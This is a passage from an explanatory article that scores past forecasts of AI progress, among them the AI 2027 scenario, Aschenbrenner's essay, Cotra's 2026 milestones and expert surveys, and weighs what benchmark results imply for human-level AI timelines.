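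AI may not fully explain the timing. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people were about to solve the problem without AI, and an estimate of 2050 was wrong about mathematics as well as AI. Masullo's work can't explain the hundreds of other results.

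### Forecasts that were too early

Company leaders' public forecasts are hard to score because so many of them say only that something could happen. Dario Amodei, for example, said that powerful AI could arrive in 2026. As of December 2026, AI has outdone every living mathematician on some problems, but in his essays Amodei still treats the most critical levels of ability as lying ahead. If the year ends without powerful AI, that won't prove him wrong. Ursula von der Leyen did predict that AI would be "approaching" human reasoning by 2026, but that wording is loose enough for her to claim success.

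Less prominent people made firmer predictions that turned out wrong. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, by the end of 2025. The best score the paper records is 37.2%. Another person predicted that a small, continuously learning model would match GPT-4 within six months, which did not happen.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade) and four as undecided. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong.

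"AI 2027" has the most detailed record because the AI Futures Project included many numerical predictions in the scenario. In early 2026 the group calculated, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, though its annual revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its rivals were at most two months behind it, rather than the predicted three to nine.

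By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was far ahead of the forecast. According to Todd, the scenario predicted that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects, which had apparently not happened. Lifland's group made their largest error in forecasting public attention to AI, though they suspect they chose a poor measure of it.

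The group also uses this pace to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. Its figures imply that the scenario reaches this milestone about 20 months after April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's speed, it would take 27 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 33 months, until early 2028. The method is sensible for the next step, but it assumes that the scenario will be as accurate about the future as it has been about the past. A scenario can be roughly right about revenue and test scores for a year and a half and still be wrong about what happens once AI begins to do the research, which the date depends on.

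The public gave slow forecasts on the panel, but in earlier surveys it had given some of the fastest forecasts of any group. Americans surveyed in 2018 collectively gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2026. It has not arrived, although one miss can't refute a 50% forecast. In 2023 the median guess was that AGI was two years away. Nobody can score that forecast because the pollsters didn't define AGI.

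Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd expected the same, despite being more optimistic than most about AI itself.

### From test scores to human-level AI

The best argument for moving dates earlier is that short-range and long-range forecasts often rest on the same reasoning. Teams in the 2022 tournament who gave late dates argued that making models larger might stop working and that AI would then need new breakthroughs. People who believed this had reason to expect modest test scores in 2025 and late dates for AGI, and the actual scores are evidence against that view. The 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem and 24 years to reach HLMI, so they thought the two were about equally far away. AI has solved such a problem in three years. Anyone who trusted both forecasts should now suspect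 that 2047 is too late for HLMI.

But the same comparison can support the opposite conclusion, that the researchers may have misjudged only how difficult mathematics is for AI. AI solved the famous problem without becoming able to do most jobs. Williams suggests that the kind of intelligence that proves the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, disagrees and calls this result the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

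Ajeya Cotra's forecasts help show where AI progress has been uneven. In January 2026 she listed ten tasks and gave AI an 80% chance of doing each of five by the end of the year and a 20% chance of doing each of the others. When she scored them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI had finished a Pokémon game and earned full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably also made a simple story game and produced publishable mathematics. That is up to four successes by August, while her probabilities implied five by December. AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, which requires months of reliable judgement and coordination with caterers and photographers.

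Cotra estimates that AI is reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she predicted. She does not automatically apply that speed-up to her forecasts of more extreme events, partly because she picked tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Epoch AI similarly notes that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research that involves millions of lines of code.

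Some direct evidence suggests that short-range accuracy has little to do with people's long-range views. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner, and if anything slightly more so. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely people thought various catastrophes were by 2100. The tournament result concerns risks rather than dates, and the survey included few people with very long timelines. Still, neither result supports favouring early dates on the grounds that the people who expect them are good at forecasting test scores.

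Two people can expect the same test scores and draw different conclusions from them. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades. An important part of their disagreement is how much a high score shows about progress towards HLMI. Test results can't settle that question, however well either of them predicts them.

Mathematics and coding are a large part of AI research, so forecasters who underestimated progress in both have good reason to move their dates for an Automated Coder or automated research earlier. The record is weaker evidence about HLMI, which also requires robots, because none of the tests scored here involves one. The forecasts due in 2030 will provide more evidence about ordinary work. The expert panel has forecast how much of Americans' work AI will assist with by then, and the tournament asked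 about the share of adults in the labour force in rich countries, as well as Bostrom's verdict on AGI.
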